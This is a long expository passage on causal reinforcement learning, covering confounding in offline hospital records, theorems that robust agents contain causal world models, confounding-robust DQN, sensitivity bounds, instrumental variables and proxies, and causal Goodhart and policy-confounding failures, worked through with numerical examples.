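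They also have an answer to the greedy casino. A gambler may not realise that drink and blinking lights are drawing him to a machine, but a program's interface defines its inputs, so its choices are unlikely to have causes it doesn't observe. This is a good reply for a program that plays on its own account, but a weaker one for a program that takes over from a person. In Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation with a doctor whose instinct was always right, the program met the executability condition but got worse results than the doctor. The condition guarantees accurate estimates given what the agent observes, but someone else may observe more.

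The agent must also choose the actions itself. If doctors can override a program's advice, the treatment a patient receives again depends on things only the doctors noticed. The program could still learn the effect of its recommendations, because it chose those itself, but comparing patients by the treatment they received would bring the confounding back.

### Randomising treatment in the hospital

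The hospital example shows how much an agent can learn by acting. Suppose the program that learned from the records to withhold the drug now treats 10,000 new patients and tosses a coin to decide whether each one gets the drug. It still can't observe which patients are severely ill.

| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the drug | 2,375 of 2,500 survive | 1,500 of 2,500 survive | 3,875 of 5,000 survive (0.775) |
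| Does not receive it | 2,250 of 2,500 survive | 1,000 of 2,500 survive | 3,250 of 5,000 survive (0.65) |

These are the expected numbers. The last column now gives the true causal effects, because the coin has made the proportion of severe cases the same in both groups. Q-learning, with the same update rule and the same missing variable, would move its estimates towards 0.775 for giving the drug and 0.65 for withholding it. It would then recommend the drug for everyone, which in this example is the best policy even for a doctor who knows how ill each patient is.

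Survival during the trial averages 0.7125, compared with 0.7425 under the doctors, who were already giving the drug to most of the severe patients. About 300 more people per 10,000 therefore die in the trial than would have died under the doctors. The learned policy saves about 325 more per 10,000 than the doctors did, so after a trial of 10,000 patients, the hospital would have to treat roughly 9,200 more under the learned policy to make up the loss. A program that shifted patients to the better treatment as evidence accumulated would lose fewer, but any program that experiments in this hospital has to withhold a useful drug from some people who need it.

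### What acting can't reveal in hindsight

Even an agent that acts can reach only part of Pearl's third level, counterfactuals. Schulte and Poupart divide counterfactual questions into two kinds. A *what-if* question is about what would follow if the agent took a different action from the one it chose, without using knowledge of the actual outcome. A *hindsight* question also uses that knowledge.

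What-if questions cause no trouble when the behaviour policy is executable, because the agent's choice gives it no information that it didn't already have. The coach, however, learns something from the player's choice. Suppose he sees a player near the goal who doesn't shoot, and asks how likely the player would have been to score if ordered to shoot. The probability is zero, since only an injured player holds back. The coach therefore has three different probabilities of scoring from near the goal: 1/2 when he sees a player choose to shoot, 1/4 when he orders a shot without knowing what the player would have done, and zero when he overrules a player who had decided not to shoot.

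Hindsight questions are harder. Suppose a healthy player near the goal doesn't shoot, and his team scores a moment later. The goal shows that the goalkeeper was injured, so an earlier shot would certainly have gone in. But healthy players who shoot from near the goal score only half the time, so an agent that just counts how often its shots succeed would put the chance at one half. To answer correctly, it needs a model in which the goalkeeper's injury explains the later goal and would also have affected the earlier shot.

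This limit matters for judging past decisions, such as whether a drug killed a particular patient. It matters less for choosing a policy, because nobody knows the outcome when they have to choose. Schulte and Poupart themselves say that the use of hindsight in reinforcement learning isn't yet clear. One use they mention is generating artificial training examples from real ones, by working out what would have happened after another action. They report that this made learning faster in a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues.

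### Many experiments or a learned causal model?

Executability explains why an agent can estimate the effects of its actions, but not how programs with no explicit causal model can handle complex games that seem to require causal reasoning. There are two rival explanations for this.

One view is that agents succeed in games because they can run so many experiments. In a toy world, an agent can try almost everything, so it can find out what works without understanding why. On this view, success in games is weak evidence of how an agent would do where experiments are slow or dangerous.

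The other explanation is that the neural network builds something that functions as a causal model. The learning rule doesn't require one, but it may be the simplest way to solve a wide range of problems, and larger networks trained on more varied tasks might then develop general causal reasoning. Sceptics reply that the network may only have learned which move suits which situation, by discarding bad moves over a very large amount of training.

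Both explanations predict that the agent will play well in the world where it trained. Their predictions differ if that world changes and the agent can't practise again. An agent that relies on a table of successful moves could then fail, while one with a model of the causes could work out what the change implies.

### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study this situation mathematically. They consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment, makes a decision and receives a reward, which they call utility. The environment may then change through *local interventions*, which fix a variable at some value or transform it in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by adding a constant. It may also change through random mixtures of these interventions. δ denotes the agent's regret.

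If an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility. The reconstructed model includes the direction of each causal link and all the probabilities, including those of variables the agent never observes. The result holds for almost all environments, except those where the numbers happen to balance exactly. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model can find decisions with low regret.

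The proof works by finding the changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. An invented example shows how a switch can reveal a causal effect. A program has to guess whether each patient is ill, and scores a point for each correct guess. It sees no symptoms but knows how each ward was filled. A share p of the patients have been given a treatment that leaves an unknown fraction q of them ill, and the rest are certain to be ill. The proportion of ill patients is

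pq + (1 − p).

A program that guesses well will switch from "ill" to "well" when this falls below one half. If it switches at p = 0.625, q must be 0.2. We can tell from its guesses, without looking inside the program, that it has learned how well the treatment works.

Richens and Everitt make a similar point with the example of a human doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. If the doctor can judge each patient's risk immediately, without first making random decisions to see what happens, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical program with the same ability would need a similar causal model.

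The theorem gives the second explanation some support, but under demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with a large set of changes to every relevant variable. The proof covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as a diagnosis or a prediction. It excludes MDPs in which an action influences the reward by changing the state, which make up most of the problems people use reinforcement learning for. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to these MDPs.

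A more basic limit is that the theorem shows that an agent that adapts well must have a causal model, but leaves open whether any training method will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt argue that training on many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, since it can't do well on all of them otherwise. This is the hope behind *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. But they add that the incentive is useless if the training data don't determine the causes. A program trained only on the hospital's confounded records could never become robust in this sense, however large its network.

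### From changed worlds to new goals

A later theorem covers actions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose environment stays the same while its goals vary. The environment is an MDP without a fixed reward, in which the agent sees the whole state and can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

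The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can extract a *world model* from it. The term is a loose one, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from generated video to learned simulators. Here it means an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. For n above 1, the error is limited by

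|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.105 of the truth for goals of up to 51 steps, and within about 0.033 for goals of up to 501. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The method relies on either-or choices. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes turns on a light. The agent must pull the lever 100 times, but first it has to bet on whether the light will come on at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent will bet on more than k when k is low and on at most k when k is high. If it changes its bet at about k = 30, the light comes on roughly 30 per cent of the time.

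The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. With 501 steps, δ at 0.1 and a true probability of 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.002, twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard and know nothing about a rare but deadly side effect. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn unlikely transitions unless they are close to perfect or pursue very long goals.

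They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned any of the probabilities, only which action is best. In the randomised hospital, a program could make the right choice for every patient without knowing whether the drug raised survival by 12 points or two.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from data produced by random actions, which can't be confounded. All of them failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents could handle longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, although the environment was tiny compared with a hospital.

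Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals. Suppose a program has learned how each drug changes a patient's heart rate and blood pressure, which the hospital always measures together. It can plan for any goal stated in these two numbers without knowing whether one drives the other. But if a surgeon fits a pacemaker that holds the heart rate constant, the program needs that knowledge to predict the blood pressure. A program that handles every request in a familiar hospital may therefore be unprepared for a change in how the hospital works.

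The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, an assumption that fails most clearly in hospitals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that may act differently in the same situation. It also uses goals composed of only two different sub-goals to show that less general agents contain a model. Like the earlier theorems, it assumes that the agent is already competent.

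One conclusion from Richens and colleagues helps the critics. If every general agent contains an accurate model of its world, then training such an agent is at least as hard as learning that model. They list confounding and limited data among the obstacles. They argue that when an agent can't learn the model in advance, it will have to do some of its learning online, at whatever speed the environment allows. An Atari emulator responds almost immediately, but a hospital that measures 90-day survival has to wait 90 days for each reward.

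## The case for repairing the algorithms with causal assumptions

A third group of researchers agrees that confounded records mislead Q-learning and that a hospital can't let a program experiment freely. They would keep reinforcement learning but give the program an explicit assumption about what may be missing from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an agent with a causal model of its environment, such as a diagram showing which variables influence which. They argue that the standard methods already rely on an unstated causal model. Using Q-learning on hospital records, for instance, means assuming there are no hidden confounders.

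### Bounds that assume nothing

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about what the records leave out. In the hospital example, where doctors reacted to a severity that nobody recorded, half of the patients received the drug and 63.5 per cent of those survived. To work out how many would survive if everyone received it, an analyst also needs to know how the other half would have fared on the drug, which nobody observed. Anywhere from none to all of them might have survived. The same reasoning applies to withholding the drug from everyone.

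| Policy | Worst case | Best case | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.5 × 0.635 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3175 | 0.5 × 0.635 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8175 | 0.775 |
| Treat nobody | 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425 | 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.925 | 0.65 |

Both ranges contain the truth, but they overlap too much for the records alone to show which policy is better. The drug's effect could be anywhere from −60.75 to +39.25 percentage points. More patients wouldn't narrow this range, because each new record also lacks the outcome under the treatment the patient didn't receive. With two treatments and two possible outcomes, the range for the effect is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so an analyst who assumes nothing can never prove from such records that one treatment is better.

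The problem gets worse with longer treatments. If doctors make ten decisions in a row and each one splits the patients evenly between two options, about one patient in 1,000 follows any given sequence. The analyst has to fill in the outcomes of all the others, so the estimated survival rate can range from almost 0 to almost 1.

The records do show that exactly 74.25 per cent of the doctors' patients survived. Neither policy in the table guarantees a survival rate that high, so a hospital that wanted a guarantee would leave the decisions to its doctors.

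### A deep Q-network that assumes the worst

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for single decisions. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) builds them into DQN. The resulting program, Causal-DQN, learns from the play of a demonstrator, another program with access to more information. Causal-DQN estimates a lower bound on the value of each action and takes the action with the highest bound.

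Ordinary DQN uses each record to update only the action that the demonstrator took. Causal-DQN updates every action, with one of two targets:

- for the action that the demonstrator took, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- for every other action, rₘᵢₙ + γ min_s″ maxₐ′ Q(s″, a′)

The first is DQN's usual target. The second supposes that any other action would have brought the lowest possible reward, rₘᵢₙ, and led to the worst possible state, s″. The program finds that state approximately, by sampling states at random and keeping the one with the lowest estimated value. Averaged over many records, the two targets give

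Q(s, a) = P(a | s) E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | s, a ] + (1 − P(a | s)) [ rₘᵢₙ + γ min_s″ maxₐ′ Q(s″, a′) ]

where P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s. For a single decision with a reward of 1 for survival, this is the worst-case calculation in the table above. Li and colleagues prove that repeated updates settle on one set of values and that these never exceed the true ones, as long as every action sometimes occurs in every state.

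Their version of Pong shows how the rule can help. The demonstrator can see the opponent, but the learner can't. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are. Suppose that in some position the demonstrator aims for the corner 90 per cent of the time and wins 60 per cent of those points, and aims for the centre the other 10 per cent of the time and wins 95 per cent of those. DQN would aim for the centre, because 0.95 is higher than 0.60. Causal-DQN would aim for the corner, because its lower bound is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, compared with 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for the centre.

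The rule favours actions that the demonstrator takes often, which is a weakness when the demonstrator's habits are a poor guide for someone who sees less. In the hospital, the lower bounds are 0.3175 for giving the drug and 0.425 for withholding it, so Causal-DQN would withhold the drug from everyone, just as Q-learning did. It would predict only 42.5 per cent survival, and the actual rate would be higher, but patients would still fare worse than under the doctors.

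Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 Atari games. Their demonstrator was a strong actor-critic program with a memory that saw the whole screen in colour. They mapped which parts of the screen influenced its decisions, then hid some of these from the learner, which saw four grey frames. In six games they list only the score and the remaining lives as hidden. They trained each program for a million steps and repeated this five times. The table gives the average scores for some of the games. In the last row, random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 1.

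| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN practising in the masked game | DQN learning from the demonstrator | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent and score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score and time | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnel and the score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Breakout | Score and lives | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
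| Seaquest | Score and lives | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| Mean of all 12 games | | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat every version of DQN in all 12 games and beat the demonstrator in seven. In Gopher, where the player guards carrots, the demonstrator tracked the gopher as it moved underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the gopher there, so it waited near the centre and moved when a hole appeared, which worked better.

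Confounding may not be the main reason DQN did so badly. The version that learned from its own play can't have suffered from confounding, yet it averaged only 2.2 in Breakout. It probably needed more practice, since Li and colleagues say that it begins to learn after about 3 million steps. Mnih and colleagues' original DQN averaged 168 after 10 million frames, and hiding the score and lives hardly makes the game harder.

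The version that learned from the demonstrator may have overestimated actions it had rarely seen, which can happen even when nothing is hidden. Causal-DQN lowers the values of such actions either way. A program that simply imitated the demonstrator might also have scored well. Li and colleagues compare their method only with versions of DQN, so their results can't separate these explanations.

The games also differ from the setting of the proof. The proof assumes that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at every step, but the opponent in Pong stays close to where it was a moment earlier. The demonstrator's play also included some random actions, which hospital records lack.

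With a second, stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN's average fell to 0.55 of the demonstrator's level, although its raw scores rose in seven games. In Boxing it lost, because this demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the learner couldn't see. When Li and colleagues hid the other half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

### Limits on how strongly a hidden factor can act

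An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming that hidden factors had only a limited influence on the doctors. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, use a common version of this idea, called a *sensitivity model*. It compares the odds of an action given everything relevant, including the hidden factor u, with the odds given the recorded state alone:

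1/Γ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor had no influence on the choice. In the hospital, doctors treated half of all patients, so the odds of treatment were 1 to 1. Among severe cases they treated 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, so the correct Γ is 9.

The limit on the odds restricts how far the analyst may reweight the recorded patients. At Γ = 2, each treated patient can have a weight between 0.75 and 1.5, and the weights must average 1. In the best case for the drug, the patients who died get the lowest weight, so survival is at most 1 − 0.365 × 0.75 = 0.726. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

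| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if nobody is treated | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.85 | Withhold the drug |
| 2 | 0.476 to 0.726 | 0.775 to 0.888 | Withhold the drug |
| 3 | 0.423 to 0.757 | 0.700 to 0.900 | None |
| 9 | 0.353 to 0.797 | 0.472 to 0.917 | None |
| No limit | 0.3175 to 0.8175 | 0.425 to 0.925 | None |

An analyst who chose Γ = 2 would recommend the wrong policy while claiming to have allowed for hidden factors. The ranges begin to overlap at a Γ of about 2.4. Above that, an analyst using the method in this hospital would avoid recommending the wrong policy, but couldn't recommend any policy at all.

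### What no amount of data can settle

Kausik and colleagues prove that even a good limit on Γ doesn't make a policy's value recoverable. They construct two decision problems that produce identical data but give the same policy different values. In a simplified version, an operator can press a button every minute. Pressing works only when a light is on, and the log doesn't record whether the light is on.

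In factory A, the light is on 60 per cent of the time, and the operator presses in 40 per cent of the lit minutes and 60 per cent of the dark ones. In factory B, the light is on 40 per cent of the time, and the operator presses in 60 per cent of the lit minutes and 40 per cent of the dark ones. In both logs, the operator presses 48 per cent of the time and half of the presses succeed, so no method can tell from the log which factory it came from, even though the confounding is mild, with a Γ of about 1.6. Always pressing would succeed 60 per cent of the time in factory A but only 40 per cent of the time in factory B.

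So no estimate based on such data is *consistent*, that is, sure to approach the truth as the data grow. The unavoidable error increases with H, the number of decisions. Kausik and colleagues also show that slight confounding over a few decisions does limited harm. If Γ is 1 + ε for some small ε, the error of *fitted Q-evaluation*, a standard method that estimates a policy's value with Bellman updates, grows no faster than εH².

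These results assume that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, like an accident during treatment. If the same value persists, fitted Q-evaluation can fail even when the doctors ignored the variable. Suppose half of all patients tolerate a drug and stay well however often they take it. The others are ill after any dose and well after any day of rest. Doctors toss a coin each day to choose between a dose and rest. After the first day, two thirds of the patients who look well are tolerant, so two thirds of the doses given to such patients leave them well.

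A program given only whether a patient is well today will multiply these fractions together and estimate that about 1 per cent of patients would be well after ten daily doses. The true figure is 50 per cent. Kausik and colleagues prove that in the worst case the true value of a policy grows in proportion to H, while the estimate grows no faster than the logarithm of H.

Persistence can also make it possible to infer the hidden variable, since a patient's record soon shows whether they tolerate the drug. For variables that stay fixed throughout each record, Kausik and colleagues sort the records into groups that behave alike, evaluate the policy in each group and average the results. They prove that this gives consistent estimates if the records are long enough, the groups differ clearly in some situation, and the data cover what the policy would do. They tested the method on simulated sepsis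 patients whose records ran to 60 steps, hiding which patients had diabetes, and report much better results than with methods that ignored the hidden condition.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one. Kausik and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard when the hidden variable is fixed, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Their own method improves a policy step by step and may stop at one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

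### Instruments and proxies

Additional measurements can produce a single estimate where the bounds give only a range. An *instrumental variable* is something that changes the treatment, has no other influence on the outcome and is unrelated to the hidden factors. Suppose the hospital's computer reminds doctors about the drug on randomly chosen days. On ordinary days they give it to 10 per cent of mild cases and 90 per cent of severe ones, and on reminder days to 20 and 100 per cent. The reminder raises the overall treatment rate from 50 to 60 per cent and survival from 74.25 to 75.5 per cent. Dividing the 1.25-point gain in survival by the 0.1 increase in the treatment rate gives the drug's true effect, 12.5 points, without the analyst needing to know who was severely ill.

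The calculation fails if the reminder is connected with survival other than through the drug. If the computer sends reminders on busy days, when survival is two points lower for everyone, the estimate becomes (1.25 − 2)/0.1 = −7.5 points and the drug appears harmful. Because the reminder changes so few treatments, dividing by 0.1 turns a two-point error into a 20-point one.

Even a valid instrument can give a misleading estimate. If the reminder changed treatment only for mild cases, the estimate would be the drug's effect on those patients, which is five points. Some methods avoid this problem by assuming that the effect of treatment doesn't depend on the hidden variable, but that assumption is false in this hospital.

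A *proxy* is an imperfect measurement of the hidden variable. Imagine a blood test that is positive in 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. Treating the result as if it were severity and comparing patients with the same result changes the apparent effect of the drug only from −21.5 to −15.8 points. But an analyst who knows the test's error rates can correct for them. Of the 3,175 treated patients who survived, 2,255 had a positive test. If S of them were severe cases, then

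0.8 S + 0.2 (3,175 − S) = 2,255, so S = 2,700,

which is correct. Repeating this for the other groups recovers the true effect. When the error rates are unknown, a second proxy can sometimes take their place.

This depends on the test having the same error rates whatever the treatment. Suppose nurses take the blood after treatment, and the drug lowers the share of positive tests in severe cases from 80 to 60 per cent. The same correction then gives 65.7 per cent survival if everyone is treated and 72.5 per cent if nobody is, which again favours withholding the drug. A proxy must also contain enough information. A yes-or-no test can't distinguish between three levels of severity, and one that is positive equally often in mild and severe cases is useless.

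da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report that their own proxy-based method earned 65 per cent more reward under confounding. Their tests used artificial tasks that they built for the purpose, so they show what a method of this kind can gain when a suitable proxy exists.

### Carrying a policy to a new population

An estimate that is correct for one hospital may be wrong for another. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) deals with both this problem and unmeasured confounding by combining records from two sources, neither of which matches the place where people will use the policy.

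Their method splits the question into two parts and uses a different source to answer each. Suppose a drug raises survival from 80 to 90 per cent in patients with healthy kidneys but lowers it from 60 to 50 per cent in patients with kidney disease. In the first hospital, 10 per cent of patients have the disease, so treating everyone gives 86 per cent survival and treating nobody gives 78. A new hospital wants a single rule for all its patients because it can't test their kidneys before treatment. The drug works there as it does in the first hospital, but nobody has measured how common the disease is. A second hospital serves a population similar to the new hospital's, and 60 per cent of that population has the disease. But the second hospital uses a different version of the drug, so its survival figures don't apply.

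Combining the first hospital's survival rates with the second hospital's mix of patients gives an overall survival rate of 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66 with the drug and 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.68 without it. The second hospital should therefore withhold the drug, although giving it was the better choice at the first.

This calculation needs the drug's causal effects, but the first hospital's records may be confounded. Liao and colleagues estimate the effects with instrumental variables, adding proxies when the treatment itself changes the dividing variable. They then consider all the models that fit the data reasonably well and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Unlike the bounds in the hospital example, this caution covers only the uncertainty from limited data, so it doesn't protect against an invalid instrument.

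For problems with several decisions, Liao and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks with the square root of the number of records in the smaller source, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as much data. The shortfall grows with the square of the number of decisions, and also when the instruments are weak or the sources contain few patients treated as the best policy would treat them. The proof assumes bell-shaped random variation of a known size and knowledge of which parts of each hospital match the new one. They report that simulations support the method, but they generated the data from a small model in which the instruments were valid by design.

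### Assumptions that the data can't check

Critics can cite Kausik and colleagues' own theorem against this approach. The hospital's records would look the same whether the correct Γ was 1 or 9, and no test of those records can fully establish that an instrument has no hidden connection with survival. An analyst can avoid a wrong assumption by making a weaker one, but the range may then be too wide to support a recommendation.

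The defenders' best reply is that Q-learning has the same problem. On the hospital's records it gives the same answer as a sensitivity model with Γ = 1, which is the strongest assumption in the table and no easier to check. Stating the assumption at least lets people with other knowledge challenge it. An analyst can report that the case for withholding the drug fails if an unrecorded factor multiplied the odds of treatment by more than about 2.4. The doctors know they treated nine in ten severe cases, so they could reject the recommendation immediately.

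Cautious methods can recommend a change of policy. In a simulated world of 16 squares, Kausik and colleagues trained policies to maximise their worst-case value, and their worst-case values eventually exceeded the true value of the policy that had produced the data. The guarantee of improvement depended on having the right Γ, and the hidden variable took a fresh value at each step.

Wide bounds can also reduce the amount of experimentation needed, which is one aim of the work Bareinboim and colleagues describe on learning first from records and then by acting. Suppose the records show that 30 per cent of all patients received a third treatment and died. Then at most 70 per cent could survive if everyone received it. Once a trial has established that 77.5 per cent survive with the drug, the program can rule out the third treatment without giving it to anyone else.

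## Whether acting is enough when variables stay hidden

A program that runs its own trials avoids the confounding in other people's records, but parts of the situation may still be hidden from it. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tests whether standard algorithms can cope with this, using a small problem in which the learner makes all its own decisions and can practise without limit. One of the two algorithms still learned to manipulate a sign of good weather as if that would cause good weather.

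### A dog with a barometer

A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk and has to decide whether to wear its coat. The weather on the walk depends on the current air pressure, which the dog can't see. It can see the present weather through the window, and it can see a barometer. The barometer has a button that makes the next reading high, whatever the pressure is. In each period the dog can wait, press the button, leave with its coat or leave without it.

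In Ashton's causal graph, pressure influences the barometer reading and, one period later, the weather and the pressure. Pressing the button influences only the next reading, and it cuts the link between that reading and the pressure. Neither the button nor the barometer influences the weather.

An untouched barometer is right 90 per cent of the time. High pressure brings sun 90 per cent of the time, and low pressure brings rain just as often. The dog's rewards for the walk are as follows.

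| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

Each period spent indoors costs 1, whether the dog waits or presses the button, and the discount factor is 0.95.

Ashton trained two algorithms, the off-policy DQN and the on-policy actor-critic method A2C, with the default settings of a standard software library. DQN trained for 100,000 walks and A2C, which learns faster here, for 20,000. Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with the pressure visible and ten times with it hidden, then tested the results on 10,000 walks. The pressure in each period is independent of the last in one version of the problem and persistent in the other, with a 75 per cent chance of staying the same.

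| Version | Method | Mean reward, pressure visible | Mean reward, pressure hidden | What the dog learned when pressure was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | DQN | 5.39 | 2.05 | Press the button if the reading is low, leave without a coat if it is high (all 10 runs) |
| Independent | A2C | 4.80 | 4.15 | Wait for a high reading, then leave without a coat (all 10 runs) |
| Persistent | DQN | 4.60 | 0.87 | Press if the reading is low (8 runs), or press unless the reading is high and the sun is out (2 runs) |
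| Persistent | A2C | 4.58 | 3.58 | Follow the barometer, but wait if it reads low while the sun is out (all 10 runs) |

A direct calculation gives almost the same figures for the independent version. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. A dog that waits for a high reading waits one period on average, so it earns 4.12. A dog that presses the button at a low reading loses 1 and then walks without a coat. Rain and sun are equally likely on that walk, so the walk itself earns 0 on average. This dog averages 5.12 on half its walks and −1 on the other half, or 2.06 overall. If it had ignored the button and used the barometer to decide whether to wear a coat, it would have averaged 3.48.

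Pressing is even worse when the pressure tends to persist, because a low reading then means that the pressure is probably low and will probably stay low. The dog that presses therefore tends to walk into the rain without its coat.

Social scientists describe this kind of mistake with Campbell's law or Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. Ashton's example is a *causal Goodhart effect*, in which an agent manipulates something that predicts its goal but doesn't cause it. The mistake doesn't come from the reward, which the dog gets for a comfortable walk and not for high readings. A hospital program could make the same mistake with fever. A falling temperature often means a patient is recovering from an infection, but paracetamol lowers the temperature without curing the infection.

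### Why DQN presses the button

DQN's input contains the weather and the barometer reading but not the dog's last action. A high reading is therefore the same input whether or not the dog pressed the button, and DQN learns from a mixture of the two cases.

If the dog acts at random, as DQN does early in training, 60 per cent of the high readings are genuine, so leaving without a coat after a high reading appears to be worth 0.6 × 5.12 = 3.07. Since pressing always leads to a high reading, the Q-learning update gives it a value of −1 + 0.95 × 3.07 = 1.92. This is only slightly more than the 1.84 for wearing the coat after a low reading, and the lead depends on the share of high readings that are genuine. The update gives waiting a value of only 1.37, although waiting is really the best choice, worth about 2.7, and the true value of pressing is −1. Pressing will look better than waiting whenever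 high readings look better than low ones, because waiting produces a high reading only half the time.

Ashton suggests a similar explanation as a hypothesis, blaming both the replay of stored experience and off-policy learning. A2C's success surprised Ashton, who suggests that an on-policy method does better because its current policy carries information about its recent actions. Another possible reason is that A2C usually adds up the actual rewards over several steps before it relies on an estimate, so a wet walk counts directly against the button press that led to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

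Ashton also didn't try a *recurrent network*, which carries a summary of past inputs forward from step to step. Ashton acknowledges that adding past observations and actions to the state might solve the problem. In the independent version, one extra input recording whether the dog has just pressed the button would be enough. But Ashton replies that in real applications, an action's effects can last so long that no fixed amount of history is sure to cover them.

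The result doesn't contradict the defence based on executability, because DQN chooses its actions from its own inputs and so meets that condition. Its estimate for leaving after a high reading is a correct average over the high readings it has encountered. But that average combines two different situations, and the dog's own presses determine how often each occurs. Schulte and Poupart's result concerns values for an agent that uses both its current observation and its beliefs about the hidden part of the state. Ashton's DQN has no such beliefs and no history from which to form them. Choosing its own actions protects a program's estimates from the effects of other people's hidden reasons, but not from the effects of its own past actions when it has no record of them.

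### Habits that hide a cause

Memory doesn't fully protect an agent, because the agent can learn from its own behaviour to ignore what it remembers. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A coloured signal at the start indicates which goal is correct and is not shown again. The agent gains 1 for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. It observes its position, and its input includes past observations, so it has access to the signal throughout.

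Once the agent has learned the task, it takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once it is on a path, its location shows which signal it received, so its network can ignore the signal without losing any reward. The policy created this correlation between location and the right goal, so if something moved the agent onto the other path, its location would no longer reliably indicate the goal.

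Suau and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. They averaged the results over ten training runs. With PPO, an on-policy method, performance on the ice improved at first and then fell as the agent settled into its habit. DQN did well in both mazes when it stored its last 100,000 experiences, but with only 10,000 it also got worse on the ice. With the smaller store, making one move in ten random prevented the decline. PPO also avoided the decline when random moves replaced a fifth of its actions.

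This reverses Ashton's ranking of on-policy and off-policy learning, but the two results are compatible, and neither type of method is safer in general. The dog's observations left out the button press, so mixing experience from different behaviours merged cases that the dog needed to distinguish. In the maze, the agent had all the information it needed, and varied experience kept the network from discarding some of it.

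A hospital program could form a similar habit. If it always gives antibiotics on the first day, it can learn to ignore the record of antibiotics when it chooses the treatment for the third day. This would do no harm until a patient arrived from another hospital without having had antibiotics. Suau and colleagues used only simple grid worlds and leave open how often such habits form in realistic settings. Random moves aren't a sure remedy, since they didn't always help in another of their mazes, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door.

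### Memory and belief states

The standard way to deal with a hidden variable is to keep a belief state and revise it after every action and observation. If b is the old belief, a the action and o′ the new observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ that the hidden variable now has the value z′:

b′(z′) = α P(o′ | z′, a) Σ_z P(z′ | z, a) b(z)

The sum predicts how the hidden variable may have changed since the last step. The factor before it measures how likely the new observation is under each possible value, and α scales the results so they add up to 1.

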